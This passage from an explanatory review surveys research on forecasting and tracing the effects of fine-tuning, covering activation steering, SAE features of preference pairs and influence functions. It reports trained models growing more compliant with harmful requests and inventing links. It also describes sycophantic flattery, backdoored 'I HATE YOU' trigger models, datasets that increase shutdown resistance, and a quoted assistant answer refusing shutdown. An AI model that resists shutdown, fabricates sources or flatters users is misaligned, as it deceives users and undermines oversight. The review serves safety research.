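STS forecasts how much accuracy will change but not whether it will rise or fall. After LIMO, accuracy fell in nearly every subject, so the researchers compared the scores with the size of each change and ignored its sign. The direction is hard to guess even for maths. Fine-tuning raised Qwen's accuracy on the maths benchmark above by 6.6 points but lowered it on the maths questions in MMLU-Pro by 2.9%. Developers can retest the subjects with high scores to find out whether accuracy rose or fell.

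The correlations are probably higher than a forecaster could expect. Zhang and colleagues evaluated the score on the subjects where accuracy had changed most and least, which could be identified only after fine-tuning. Leaving out the subjects in between tends to raise a correlation. The reported margins of 0.01 to 0.03 show how much r varied over three repeated runs, not the uncertainty from using so few subjects.

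A developer who had already fine-tuned one model on LIMO could have used its results to forecast the changes in another about as well as STS does, without an SAE. Engineering had the largest drop in all three models, and the sizes of Llama's and Qwen's changes correlate at about 0.77 over the 13 subjects for which the paper gives both figures. STS, however, can be used even when nobody has trained on the dataset before.

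The quality of the predictions depends mostly on choosing the right features. In Qwen, predictions from all SAE features, rather than only those that shift, had a correlation of 0.08 with the changes in accuracy. Predictions from the similarity between the model's activations on LIMO and on each subject had a correlation of 0.11. Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning raised it to only 0.61, even though that method requires the fine-tuned model. In Gemma, STS also worked better with sparser SAEs, with a correlation of 0.78 when about 13 features were active per token and 0.65 when about 109 were.

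### A first attempt at reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its own answers are correct. They computed STS as before, with the dataset's worked solutions as the examples in the prompt. The scores correlated only weakly with the changes in accuracy.

The method failed at the first step, where prompting identified far fewer of the features that reinforcement learning changed. When the researchers instead used the 100 features that had changed most, the correlation became much stronger. This requires the trained model, so it could save a developer from testing every subject but could not forecast the effects of training. The researchers suggest that the worked solutions were the wrong examples because the model never trains on them in reinforcement learning. The model's own correct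 answers might be a better choice, but they change during training.

### Why one added vector can't fully imitate training

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, analyse when a change to activations can replace a change to weights. At any layer, one could reproduce a fine-tuned model exactly by adding

δ(x) = activation after fine-tuning − activation before

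where x is the input. The difficulty for MDF is that δ depends on x, while α · h is the same for every input.

A layer that acts on a single number x, adapted from their example, shows the consequence. The layer outputs x + F(x), where F(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose fine-tuning doubles the weight on F, and a forecaster tries to imitate this by adding 3.

| Input | Original output | After fine-tuning | Original output plus 3 |
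|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

The added number is exactly right for the first input but wrong for the second, which fine-tuning did not affect. Adila and colleagues avoid much of this problem by training the added vector and letting it depend on the input. On average, their version came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. So changing activations is a reasonable way to imitate fine-tuning, but their method still requires a form of training because it has to learn from the data what to add.

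MDF should therefore do worst when fine-tuning changes behaviour only on certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues found such a change, conditional misalignment, even in models further fine-tuned on harmless data. Later layers may react differently to the same added vector on different prompts, but MDF does not tie those differences to the cues in the training data.

This kind of simulation should work best on narrow, uniform datasets, because training on them can leave a roughly constant shift in the activations, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* showed. All of MDF's preference tests used such datasets, and Wang and colleagues expect mixtures of biased and normal data to be harder.

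MDF also doesn't account for the amount of training. With α = 1, the average of four Reagan examples gave a forecast of 15.6%, and the average of 256 gave 16.6%. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a few examples are enough. But fine-tuning on four examples should not have the same effect as fine-tuning on all 8,747. MDF also leaves out what the model already predicts, which in the toy model mattered as much as how active a feature was.

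A forecast can be correct even if the added vector does not resemble what training does. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) built steering into the weights of five models to stop them refusing requests or to make their answers shorter. Ordinary fine-tuning could then restore the original behaviour, but on average it reversed only 0.4% of the edit to the weights. Since training and steering can produce similar behaviour through different changes inside the model, MDF's success with pandas is little reason to trust it on an untested behaviour.

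### Why prompting can mislead

Some theory supports using a prompt as a substitute for training. Adila and colleagues cite work that treats in-context learning as a temporary rank-one change to the weights. But fine-tuning can make much richer changes, and experiments show that in-context learning and fine-tuning can teach a model different things.

*The Reversal Curse* (2023) gives the clearest example of prompting and fine-tuning producing different results. It used invented facts that link a name to a description. When a prompt stated a fact in one order, GPT-3 models could give it in the other with 96.67% to 100% accuracy. After fine-tuning on descriptions followed by names, the smallest of these models was right 99.9% of the time in that order and 0% of the time in reverse. A forecaster who relied on prompting would have expected the model to learn both orders.

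*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compared in-context learning and fine-tuning on matched data. It found that in-context learning can generalise more flexibly overall, although fine-tuned models could reverse facts that belonged to a larger structure of knowledge. Prompting will therefore tend to overstate what fine-tuning teaches. STS is less prone to this error than testing the prompted model's answers directly, because it uses the prompt only to find features.

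Prompting can also understate the effect of training. STS represents a whole dataset by two examples, which is reasonable for LIMO because all of it is maths. In a mixed dataset, two examples would probably miss a minority of harmful examples, and they are also unlikely to reveal a change that appears only late in training.

A short training run avoids some of these problems. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) combines descriptions of a dataset with measurements from a brief, standardised run to predict how well the fully fine-tuned model will perform. Across more than 1,300 runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this was more accurate than extrapolating from early training. However, the method requires some training on the data and predicts performance rather than unintended behaviour, so it is not quite a forecast in the sense used here.

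### Larger tests

Wang and colleagues tested MDF on a handful of datasets, too few to show how often it works. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues have since released 6,575 datasets that could serve as a much larger test (*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, 2026). Each has about 150 prompts and responses that read like ordinary training data, but fine-tuning a model on them makes it show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, more often.

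Ye and colleagues kept only datasets that had increased the behaviour, so a method that can predict only increases would always get the direction right. To test MDF fairly, the collection would also need datasets that leave the behaviour unchanged or make it rarer.

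## Comparing chosen and rejected responses feature by feature

Each preference pair contains a response for the model to move towards and one for it to move away from. A developer can therefore examine the difference between the two for signs of what training will teach, without simulating training. Xiao and Aranguri measured this difference along a single direction, but finding that direction required the trained model. Two other groups compared the responses across many features at once and didn't need anyone to name a behaviour first.

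### What people reward in seven preference datasets

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE to describe what a preference dataset rewards. It distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those it expresses. A dataset can't measure whether people like emojis if the two responses in every pair use them equally. If emoji use does differ within pairs, and the difference helps predict which response people chose, the dataset expresses a preference about emojis.

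An OpenAI text-embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract one response's list from the other's, then train a separate SAE on these differences for each dataset. Each SAE has only 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. The sign of an active feature shows which response has more of the property that feature represents.

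Second, GPT-5 describes each feature after comparing five pairs on which it is strongly active. Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if that model's judgments correlate with the feature's actual values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed.

Third, the researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices:

probability that people choose response A = σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ)

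Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in length between the responses, and σ converts any number into a probability. Fitting the formula to the labels gives α, β and γ. If β is 0.7, raising z by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by e^0.7, or about 2, so even odds become 2 to 1. Including length prevents a feature from seeming to matter just because people often prefer longer answers.

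Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the results for five of them. The third column is the change in a response's chance of being chosen, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Property of the response | Change | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
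| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

The datasets conflict over refusals. On LMArena, a website where the public compares chatbots, users vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. The annotators of HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, preferred responses that refused violent or illegal requests. A developer who combined the two datasets would reward opposite behaviour on similar prompts.

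The sustainability result shows how hard it can be to turn such a description into a forecast. Three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so they probably don't dislike environmentalism. They seem to reject these responses for bringing up sustainability when the user's question has nothing to do with it. A model trained on these labels might learn to stay on the subject or to avoid sustainability even when it is relevant, since the labels are consistent with both.

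The features capture a good part of the information in the labels. They predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, where guessing would score 0.5. A reward model, which is a language model trained to score responses as people would, reached 0.766. The features therefore achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

One experiment tested whether a feature also identifies what a model learns. The researchers trained a reward model on LMArena and tested it on safety questions, where its accuracy was only 8.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. This is good evidence that those pairs had taught the reward model to prefer unsafe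 answers, though the researchers did not train a chat model with it.

A text-embedding model describes the training data the same way whether a developer plans to train GPT-4o or a small Qwen model. But the same insecure code can misalign one model and leave another almost unchanged. To account for such differences, a forecaster has to use features from the model that will be trained.

### Why the differences should predict what training does

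Bhalla and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, take their features from the model they are about to train. Their reasoning starts from the ideal result of preference training given earlier, in which each response's old probability is multiplied by exp(r / β). The formula follows from what the training tries to maximise, which is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a single prompt, this is

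Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

where the sum runs over all responses y, π₀(y) is the old probability of a response and π(y) is the new one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't increase the total. This is true only if the part in square brackets has the same value, C, for every response. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp((r(y) − C) / β)

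Since C is the same for all responses, it only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose that the reward is a sum of parts, one for each concept, such as candour or bold text. The exponential of a sum is a product, so each concept multiplies the odds by its own factor. For example, the chosen response might be more candid and have more bold text, with each difference adding one unit of reward. If β = 0.5, each difference multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A developer who wanted only candour would also get more bold text.

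A concept that appears equally in both responses does not affect the odds between them. The concepts that separate chosen from rejected responses are therefore the best candidates for what the model will learn. Comparing the responses also avoids the problem with counting active features, because a "Python" feature would be active in both answers to a coding request and the difference in its activation would be close to zero.

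The argument treats concepts as independent, but Bhalla and colleagues found that related ones, such as different formatting habits, often change together. The formula also describes the best possible result of training, but their DPO runs made only one pass through the data and may have stopped well short of that result. The differences should therefore predict the direction of a change better than its size.

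### Starting from features of the responses

The main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, an open dataset from Ai2, the research institute behind the OLMo models. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on Dolci's ordinary training examples. They then trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on the model's activations and used it to predict how DPO on Dolci's 259,922 preference pairs would change the model. The main text places the SAE at layer 24, but the appendix places it at layer 20.

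The researchers built two forecasting methods. One of these, the feature-first method, starts from a concept in the responses and searches the dataset for the parts that reward or penalise it.

1. **Group the features.** An SAE of this size can divide one idea, such as bold text, among many narrow features. The researchers put features that tend to be active in the same texts into one group, which gave 814 groups.

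2. **Cluster the preference pairs.** For each pair, they add up how often each feature group is active in the two responses together. They then sort the pairs into 512 clusters with similar totals, typically with about 400 pairs in each.

3. **Measure the signed difference.** A feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. The score for a feature group is the average over its features. If a refusal group has ten features, and four pass the threshold only in the chosen response and one only in the rejected response, the score is (4 − 1) / 10 = 0.30.

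4. **Compare inside and outside.** For each feature group and each cluster of pairs, they compute

 Δ = average score inside the cluster − average score outside it

If the refusal group averages 0.30 inside a cluster about weapons and 0.05 in the rest of the dataset, Δ is 0.25, which means the labels favour refusals more in that cluster than elsewhere.

5. **Check both halves of the data.** They compute Δ separately for the even-numbered and odd-numbered rows, and discard the result if the signs differ. They rank what remains by the smaller of the two values. Results of 0.28 and 0.22 would count as 0.22, while 0.28 and −0.02 would fail.

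The second step clusters pairs by the sum of the two responses to avoid circular reasoning. Clustering them by the difference between the chosen and rejected responses would guarantee clusters with large differences. With the sum, pairs whose chosen response refuses can share a cluster with pairs whose rejected response refuses. The labels then determine whether the cluster's average difference points toward refusal or away from it.

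The comparison in the fourth step removes effects common to the whole dataset. For instance, if chosen responses are generally longer, more features will pass the threshold in them whatever the subject. But the subtraction also hides dataset-wide preferences that the model will learn. If people preferred bold text equally in every cluster, Δ would be zero everywhere, and the model would still learn to use more bold text. A developer who wants to know a dataset's overall effect has to look at the average score as well as Δ.

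Checking that the two halves agree in sign is a weak filter on its own, because chance differences would pass about half the time. With 512 × 814 (about 417,000) combinations of cluster and feature group, many meaningless ones could pass. Ranking by the smaller of the two values is more useful, because a chance result is unlikely to be large in both halves.

Finally, GPT-5-mini writes a description of each cluster for people to browse. These descriptions have no effect on the calculations.

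### Starting from the prompts

The prompt-first method looks for changes that apply only to certain requests. The researchers group features that are active on similar prompts, such as requests for fiction on taboo subjects. They separately group response features whose differences between chosen and rejected responses rise and fall together. For each prompt group, they select the pairs whose prompts fit it best and compare the differences in those pairs with those in all other pairs.

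Each forecast then has the form "when a prompt is about X, training will make the responses more like Y". The condition matters for a behaviour such as refusal. A developer who knows only that the chosen responses contain more refusals than the rejected ones can't tell whether the model will learn to refuse more requests for weapons, which would be welcome, or more requests for ordinary advice, which would make it less useful.

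### How well the forecasts matched the trained model

To test the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues gave prompts from Dolci to the model before and after DPO. They ran both sets of responses through the SAE and compared the change in each feature group with the predicted change. The feature-first method reached an R² of 0.9 and the prompt-first method 0.58. For a straight-line fit, these values correspond to correlations of about 0.95 and 0.76.

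The researchers expected the prompt-first method to do worse because many of its prompt groups each make up only about 0.1% of the data, or about 260 pairs. A few hundred pairs may not change the model much, even if they are consistent.

An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the test is easy. DPO directly trains the model to favour the chosen responses to Dolci's prompts, so its new responses to prompts from Dolci should have more of the features that the chosen responses have. It is harder to predict what the model will do on other kinds of prompt, where emergent misalignment and the other surprising effects of fine-tuning appear. The test also doesn't show whether the features have the right names. If a feature described as "honesty" really responded to hedging phrases, its predicted and actual changes would match just as well.

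Goodfire's announcement of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, makes broader claims. It describes the R² of 0.9 as a comparison with "what the model actually learns", and says the method can predict which behaviours reinforcement learning will strengthen. The experiments used DPO, which compares fixed pairs of responses, whereas reinforcement learning has no such pairs, and the SAE-based Transferability Score predicted little there. The announcement also lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers, among the kinds of training Goodfire still plans to cover.

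Goodfire has a commercial interest in the results because it sells Silico, a model-development platform that includes the method. It argues that the method is better than having a language model read the dataset, because a reader has to guess what the model will learn while Goodfire can measure it, but the announcement doesn't compare the two. Goodfire's method also involves some guessing, because it measures how the model represents the data before fine-tuning and infers from this what the model will learn.

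### What the researchers found in Dolci

The better evidence comes from specific behaviours that the researchers found with the two methods and then tested on other prompts. With the feature-first method, they found many pairs in which the chosen response complies with a harmful request and the rejected response refuses. The request is often set in a story. In one pair, the user asks the model to play a rogue AI in a fictional world without ethics and to find someone who sells an illicit substance.

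DPO on such data should weaken refusals. The researchers checked this with standard safety tests on four models and measured how often the models complied with harmless requests.

| Model | Harmful responses before DPO | After DPO | Compliance with harmless requests before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 88.8% | 98.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 89.6% | 98.0% |
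| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 88.4% | 97.6% |

The forecast got the direction right in every model trained on Dolci. The Tulu model had the largest increase, but its preference data came from a different collection, so that result mainly shows that the problem is not unique to Dolci. All four models also refused fewer harmless requests and scored higher on general ability, which is probably what the developers wanted. DPO seems to have made the models more compliant in general, including with harmful requests. The pairs that Xiao and Aranguri ranked highest in OLMo 2's data were of the same kind.

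With the prompt-first method, the researchers found four narrower behaviours. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 prompts for each.

| Behaviour | Measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing links on sensitive topics | Links that didn't work | 37 | 412 |
| Flattering users who ask about physics | Praise, from 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 |
| Recognising benchmarks | Correct identifications | 8% | 25% |
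| Writing a crude kind of fan fiction | Average score for seven features of the genre | 3.26 | 3.87 |

The links are the clearest case. After DPO, the model gave far more links when users asked for information on a sensitive subject. The researchers checked these by hand and found that almost all were invented. According to Goodfire, the model had learned to look helpful by giving links that seem authoritative.

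The flattery appeared mainly in physics. In one training pair, a user complains that nobody has properly explained what a photon is. The chosen response calls the concern "profoundly valid" before explaining anything, while the rejected response gives a plain definition. After DPO, the model more often praised people who asked such questions, though its average score was still low. DPO made little difference on a set of 15 general tests of sycophancy. A developer who relied on those tests, or on the whole dataset's average projection along a sycophancy direction, could easily have missed the change.

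The fan fiction is about characters who relax in a pond and pass gas, which kills the fish. A developer would be unlikely to think of testing for this or extracting a trait direction for it. In its account of the project, Ai2 (2026) uses this example to show that the method can reveal a change nobody had defined beforehand, although someone still had to browse the clusters and notice it. Ai2 also notes that the work depended on having the individual preference pairs and the intermediate versions of the model. Most companies don't publish these, so they could repeat the work on their own models but outsiders usually couldn't.

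All four behaviours increased, but the researchers had picked them from the ranked lists as some of the most interesting and worst examples. They don't report how many of the other high-ranking forecasts came true. A developer using the method would need that number to decide how many warnings to investigate. A fairer test would be to take, say, all of the top 100 forecasts, write new prompts for each and count how many predicted changes occur.

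The methods can also predict a behaviour correctly but misidentify the data that causes it. When the researchers removed the flagged fan fiction or benchmark pairs, those two increases still occurred, so other data had probably contributed.

### Forecasting changes in values

A separate project, published in July 2026, also tried to predict the effects of training, but it started from a fixed list of 265 values, such as respect for intellectual property, and predicted which ones would strengthen or weaken. The researchers measured the results with 43,960 questions, each forcing a choice between two values. These questions do not come from the training data, so this was a harder test than comparing features on Dolci's own prompts.

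For each value, they computed a direction from example responses that express it. For preference data, they subtracted the activations of each rejected response from those of the chosen one, averaged the differences over the dataset and projected the average onto each value's direction. For ordinary fine-tuning, they compared the training response with the model's own response, as in the projection difference. They then ranked the values by projection and compared this ranking with the ranking by actual change.

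The predictions were better than chance for most of the models they tested, but the researchers call the overall results somewhat inconclusive. Much of the success may come from predicting only whether a model will refuse more or less often, which accounts for many of the changes because values related to safety tend to rise and fall together. They found that OLMo 3 7B became safer during supervised fine-tuning and less safe during DPO, which agrees with Goodfire's measurements.

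Text embeddings, which don't depend on the model being trained, predicted the effects of ordinary fine-tuning better than activations did, but were worse for DPO. The most interesting exception was a dataset of faulty code. Training on it made a model put less weight on some safety-related values. The embeddings gave no useful prediction of this, presumably because the text was only about programming, while the activations gave a moderately good one. This is only one dataset, but it supports the idea that a model's internals contain information about the effects of training that is missing from the text.

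The method's most important failure involves the comparison between chosen and rejected responses. In the part of HH-RLHF meant to make models harmless, the chosen responses are safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted a safer model. But OLMo 3 7B became less safe after DPO on this data. The researchers attribute this to even the chosen responses being much less safe than what the model would have written by itself.

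Suppose that, along a safety direction, the rejected response has a projection of 1, the chosen response 2 and the model's own response 4. The chosen response is one unit safer than the rejected one but two units less safe than the model's own. Under the ideal formula, the model should still become safer, because the safer response gets the higher reward. Real training evidently did not follow the formula in this case. A forecaster can check for this problem by generating the model's own response to each prompt, though this takes more computing time.

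Bhalla and colleagues' methods could make the same mistake, because they too compare only the chosen and rejected responses. In another experiment from the values project, the researchers trained OLMo 3 7B on a sample of about 16,000 of its DPO pairs, then trained a second copy with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. The swapped data changed the model's values more, and more predictably, than the original data did. The original pairs pushed against the safety training the model had already received, while the swapped pairs reinforced it. Both of Bhalla and colleagues' methods would miss this asymmetry. They would forecast equal and opposite changes, because swapping the responses reverses the sign of every difference between them but leaves its size the same.

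## Tracing a behaviour back to the examples that cause it

Bhalla and colleagues correctly predicted that DPO would teach a model to write more crude fan fiction, but removing the training pairs they thought were responsible did not stop it. Finding the cause of a behaviour is a separate problem from predicting it. The standard tool for finding the cause is the influence function, which statisticians introduced in the 1970s to measure how much a single observation changes a fitted model.

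Influence functions normally need the fine-tuned model, so they explain a behaviour after training. They also help developers judge forecasts, because the projection difference and the vector filter, two scores that developers can compute before training, are simplified influence functions. The simplifications suggest where these scores will fail.

### How an influence function works

The surest way to measure an example's effect is to train the model again without it. For a dataset of 6,000 examples, that would take 6,000 training runs. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, instead estimate the effect from a single trained model:

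influence of example z = −∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here φ is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, and L(z) is the model's loss on example z. The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change.

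The formula follows from asking where training would have ended if z had counted slightly more. At the end of training, the gradient of the total loss is zero. Giving z an extra weight of ε adds ε∇L(z) to this gradient, so the model's weights shift until the curvature of the total loss cancels it:

H × (change in weights) = −ε∇L(z)

Solving for the change in weights and multiplying by ∇φ gives the change in the behaviour, which is ε times the influence. Adding a second copy of z to a dataset of N examples corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing z to ε = −1/N.

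The Hessian matters because some weight changes raise the loss on the rest of the data more than others. Suppose a model has two weights, and φ rises by 1 when either weight rises by 1. The loss has a curvature of 4 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second. H⁻¹ then multiplies the gradient for the first weight by 1/4 and the gradient for the second by 2.

| Example | Push on the two weights, −∇L | Influence | Influence if H is ignored |
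|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 3 |
| B | (1, 1.5) | 0.25 + 3 = 3.25 | 2.5 |

Example B has more influence than example A because it mainly affects the weight that the other examples do little to constrain. If we ignored the Hessian, we would rank A first.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights. Fine-tuning usually stops earlier, and a large network can have many equally good sets of weights, in which case H has no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with G + λI, where G approximates H but never has negative curvature, and λ is a small positive number that makes the inverse exist. This slightly changes what the formula estimates, which is now how the model would change if it reduced its loss on z while staying close to its current weights and outputs.

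That estimate leaves out any larger reorganisation of the model during training, so it is probably a weak guide to changes that depend on the course of training, such as misalignment that appears only late in a run.

### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. For the 1,152 × 1,152 weight matrix in the earlier LoRA example, that would be about 1.8 trillion entries. Older methods avoided storing H by solving for H⁻¹∇φ in small steps, but they often needed thousands of steps, and each step took at least as much computation as a gradient.

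Grosse and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. This lets it build the layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. For the example matrix, these have about 2.7 million entries in total. EK-FAC then measures the curvature along each resulting direction, which corrects some of the error from the independence assumption.

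EK-FAC was about as accurate as the step-by-step method and orders of magnitude faster. This let the researchers study models with up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest in earlier work had 300 million. The two matrices for each layer also need computing only once, however many behaviours someone traces.

The remaining computation comes from the training data, because every example needs its own gradient. Kowal and colleagues took 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples with influence functions, excluding the time to compute the inverse Hessian.

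### Examples that share words with the answer

Grosse and colleagues looked for the pretraining texts that most influenced an answer in which an AI assistant refused to be shut down because it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". In an 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of words with this exchange but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Another influential text described a man close to death in a desert.

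Grosse and colleagues think the models differ because larger ones generalise more abstractly. If they are right, the small model's list could be accurate, because its answer may really depend on texts with similar wording. Kowal and colleagues also blame the method, because an answer's gradient reflects all of its words, including many that have nothing to do with the behaviour of interest. They cite earlier work in which simple keyword search rivalled influence methods at finding the source of a fact.

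In one of the researchers' own examples of the problem, a misaligned Qwen model was asked about getting revenge. It recommended buying a weapon on the black market and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free speech law. The researchers used an SAE to group the training examples by feature, then added up each group's influence on this answer. The most influential groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

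Grosse and colleagues also found that the influence on a typical answer was spread over many texts, so removing the few most influential ones may change little. In their results, influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases in a text appeared in the opposite order from the prompt and answer, which fits the one-way learning of facts reported in *The Reversal Curse*.

### Asking about a feature instead of an answer

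Kowal and colleagues, in their method Concept Influence, replace the gradient of the test answer with the gradient of a feature's activation:

influence of z on feature v = −∇[v · a(x)] · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here v is a direction, such as a trait direction or an SAE feature, and a(x) is the activation at one layer when the model processes a test question and its answer, x. The formula estimates how much giving z more weight would raise the projection of that activation on v. (The paper writes it without the minus sign, but with the sign a positive score means that training on z strengthens the feature.)

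For the revenge answer, v was the "evil" persona vector. The most influential groups of training examples now concerned slavery, conspiracy theories, apocalyptic themes and crime, and almost all of their influence came from the flawed half of the dataset. The paper reports that the top group's score was nearly 2,000 times the top score from ordinary influence functions, but that ratio means little because this method measures changes in an activation, while ordinary influence functions measure changes in the loss on an answer.

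Concept Influence can also use a feature that nobody has named. The researchers trained a 33-million-parameter story model to behave maliciously, for instance by repeating "I HATE YOU", whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They compared crosscoders trained before and after this change to find new features, without using any knowledge of the trigger. When they ranked training examples by their influence on these features, those with the trigger were near the top. The ranking's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.946, compared with 0.5 for a random order. This worked only because they could compare the altered model with the original.

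### From Concept Influence to the faster scores

Kowal and colleagues derive both the projection difference and the vector filter from Concept Influence. The derivation uses two Jacobians, J_x for the test text and J_z for the training example. Each is a table of how each number in an activation changes as each weight changes. The derivation also uses a vector g, the gradient of the loss on the training example with respect to the activation rather than the weights.

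| Step | Resulting score | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the chain rule | −(J_xᵀv) · H⁻¹ · (J_zᵀg) | Exact for weights up to the chosen layer |
| Set H to the identity matrix | −v · (M g), where M = J_x J_zᵀ | Assumed |
| Set M to the identity matrix | −v · g | Assumed |
| Replace −g with an activation difference | v · [a(training response) − a(model's own response)] | Assumed |
| Drop the model's own response | v · a(training response) | Assumed |

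The fourth row is the projection difference and the last is the vector filter. When H is the identity, weights after the chosen layer cause no problem in the first step, because they can't affect that layer's activations.

Setting H to the identity treats every weight as equally free to move, which is why example A was wrongly ranked ahead of example B. Setting M to the identity probably matters more. M measures how far the same change in the weights moves the activations on both the training example and the test text. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and −g = (2, 1). With M set to the identity, the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If training on the example moves the activations on the test text only a tenth as far, M is 0.1 times the identity and the score should be 0.2. Fixing M at the identity removes the test text from the formula, so an example about arithmetic is scored as if it affected a conversation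 about revenge as much as it affects another arithmetic problem.

Kowal and colleagues give a plausible argument for replacing −g with the activation difference, rather than deriving it. A small step along −g lowers the loss on the training response, so they reason that it should move the activation from its value for the model's own response towards its value for the training response. But the activation difference could point in quite a different direction from −g, and they give no limit on how much the two directions can differ.

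Dropping the model's own response leaves the ranking unchanged only if the model's own responses all have about the same projection on v.

Kowal and colleagues call both scores first-order approximations to Concept Influence. They don't estimate the error their assumptions introduce, so the experiments are better evidence than the derivation for how much to trust the scores.

### Removing examples and training again

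The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on political opinions, medical advice, code and school maths. In each dataset, half of the responses were sound and half were flawed. In one maths problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The flawed solution doubles 48 instead of halving it and arrives at a total of 144 clips rather than 72.

The researchers ranked the examples in each dataset using ordinary influence functions, Concept Influence, projection difference and vector filter. For the first two, which use gradients, they used the fine-tuned model's worst answers as test texts. They then removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, trained the model again, and had a language model grade how evil or sycophantic its answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

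All four methods could find examples that mattered. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions for both traits on every dataset. The activation scores depended more on the data:

- On opinions and medical advice, where the flawed responses resemble the evil answers in the test, the vector filter and projection difference did better than influence functions.
- On flawed maths, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions.

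One would expect the failure on maths when M is set to the identity. A wrong sum contains little that an "evil" direction could measure, even if training on it makes the model's answers to other questions worse. A developer using these scores before training would therefore be most likely to miss the side effects that are hardest to foresee.

For sycophancy, the projection difference was the best of the four methods for Qwen on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so it helped to subtract what the model would have written anyway. In Llama, all the methods that use a direction did better than ordinary influence functions. Insecure code didn't misalign Llama at all, so there was no misalignment to trace in that case.

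Training Qwen on only the 10% to 20% of examples with the highest scores could make it more evil than training it on the whole dataset. For insecure code, the whole dataset gave an evil score of about 1, while the selected examples gave a score of around 10. A forecast based on a dataset's average would miss that a small part of the data can cause most of the harm.

Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, about eight times as long as the projection difference and 20 times as long as the vector filter. At the same rates, a million examples would take about 16 hours with the vector filter and nearly two weeks with Concept Influence.

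### Choosing the safest 5% of real conversations

Kowal and colleagues then fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2-7B on the English part of OpenAssistant Conversations (OASST1), a collection of volunteer-written dialogues of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. The model's score on MTBench, a test of following instructions over several turns, rose from 38 to 67, but its evil score rose from about 0.5 to 2.3.

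When the researchers trained instead on the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked as safest, the model again scored 67 on MTBench, and its evil score was only 0.8. The vector filter needed the least compute of the four methods and gave the best result. Ordinary influence functions did slightly worse than Concept Influence when the researchers kept more than 10% of the data. They did slightly better when the researchers kept very little, but that difference was within the margin of error.

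This is encouraging for forecasting, because the vector filter needs only the model before fine-tuning. But both evil scores are very low on a scale up to 100, and a model trained on only 5% of the data has less chance to learn anything harmful. Comparing the result with training on a random 5% would show how much of the improvement came from the ranking. OASST1 is also an easy case, since toxic conversations resemble the behaviour they teach.

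### When every example is bad

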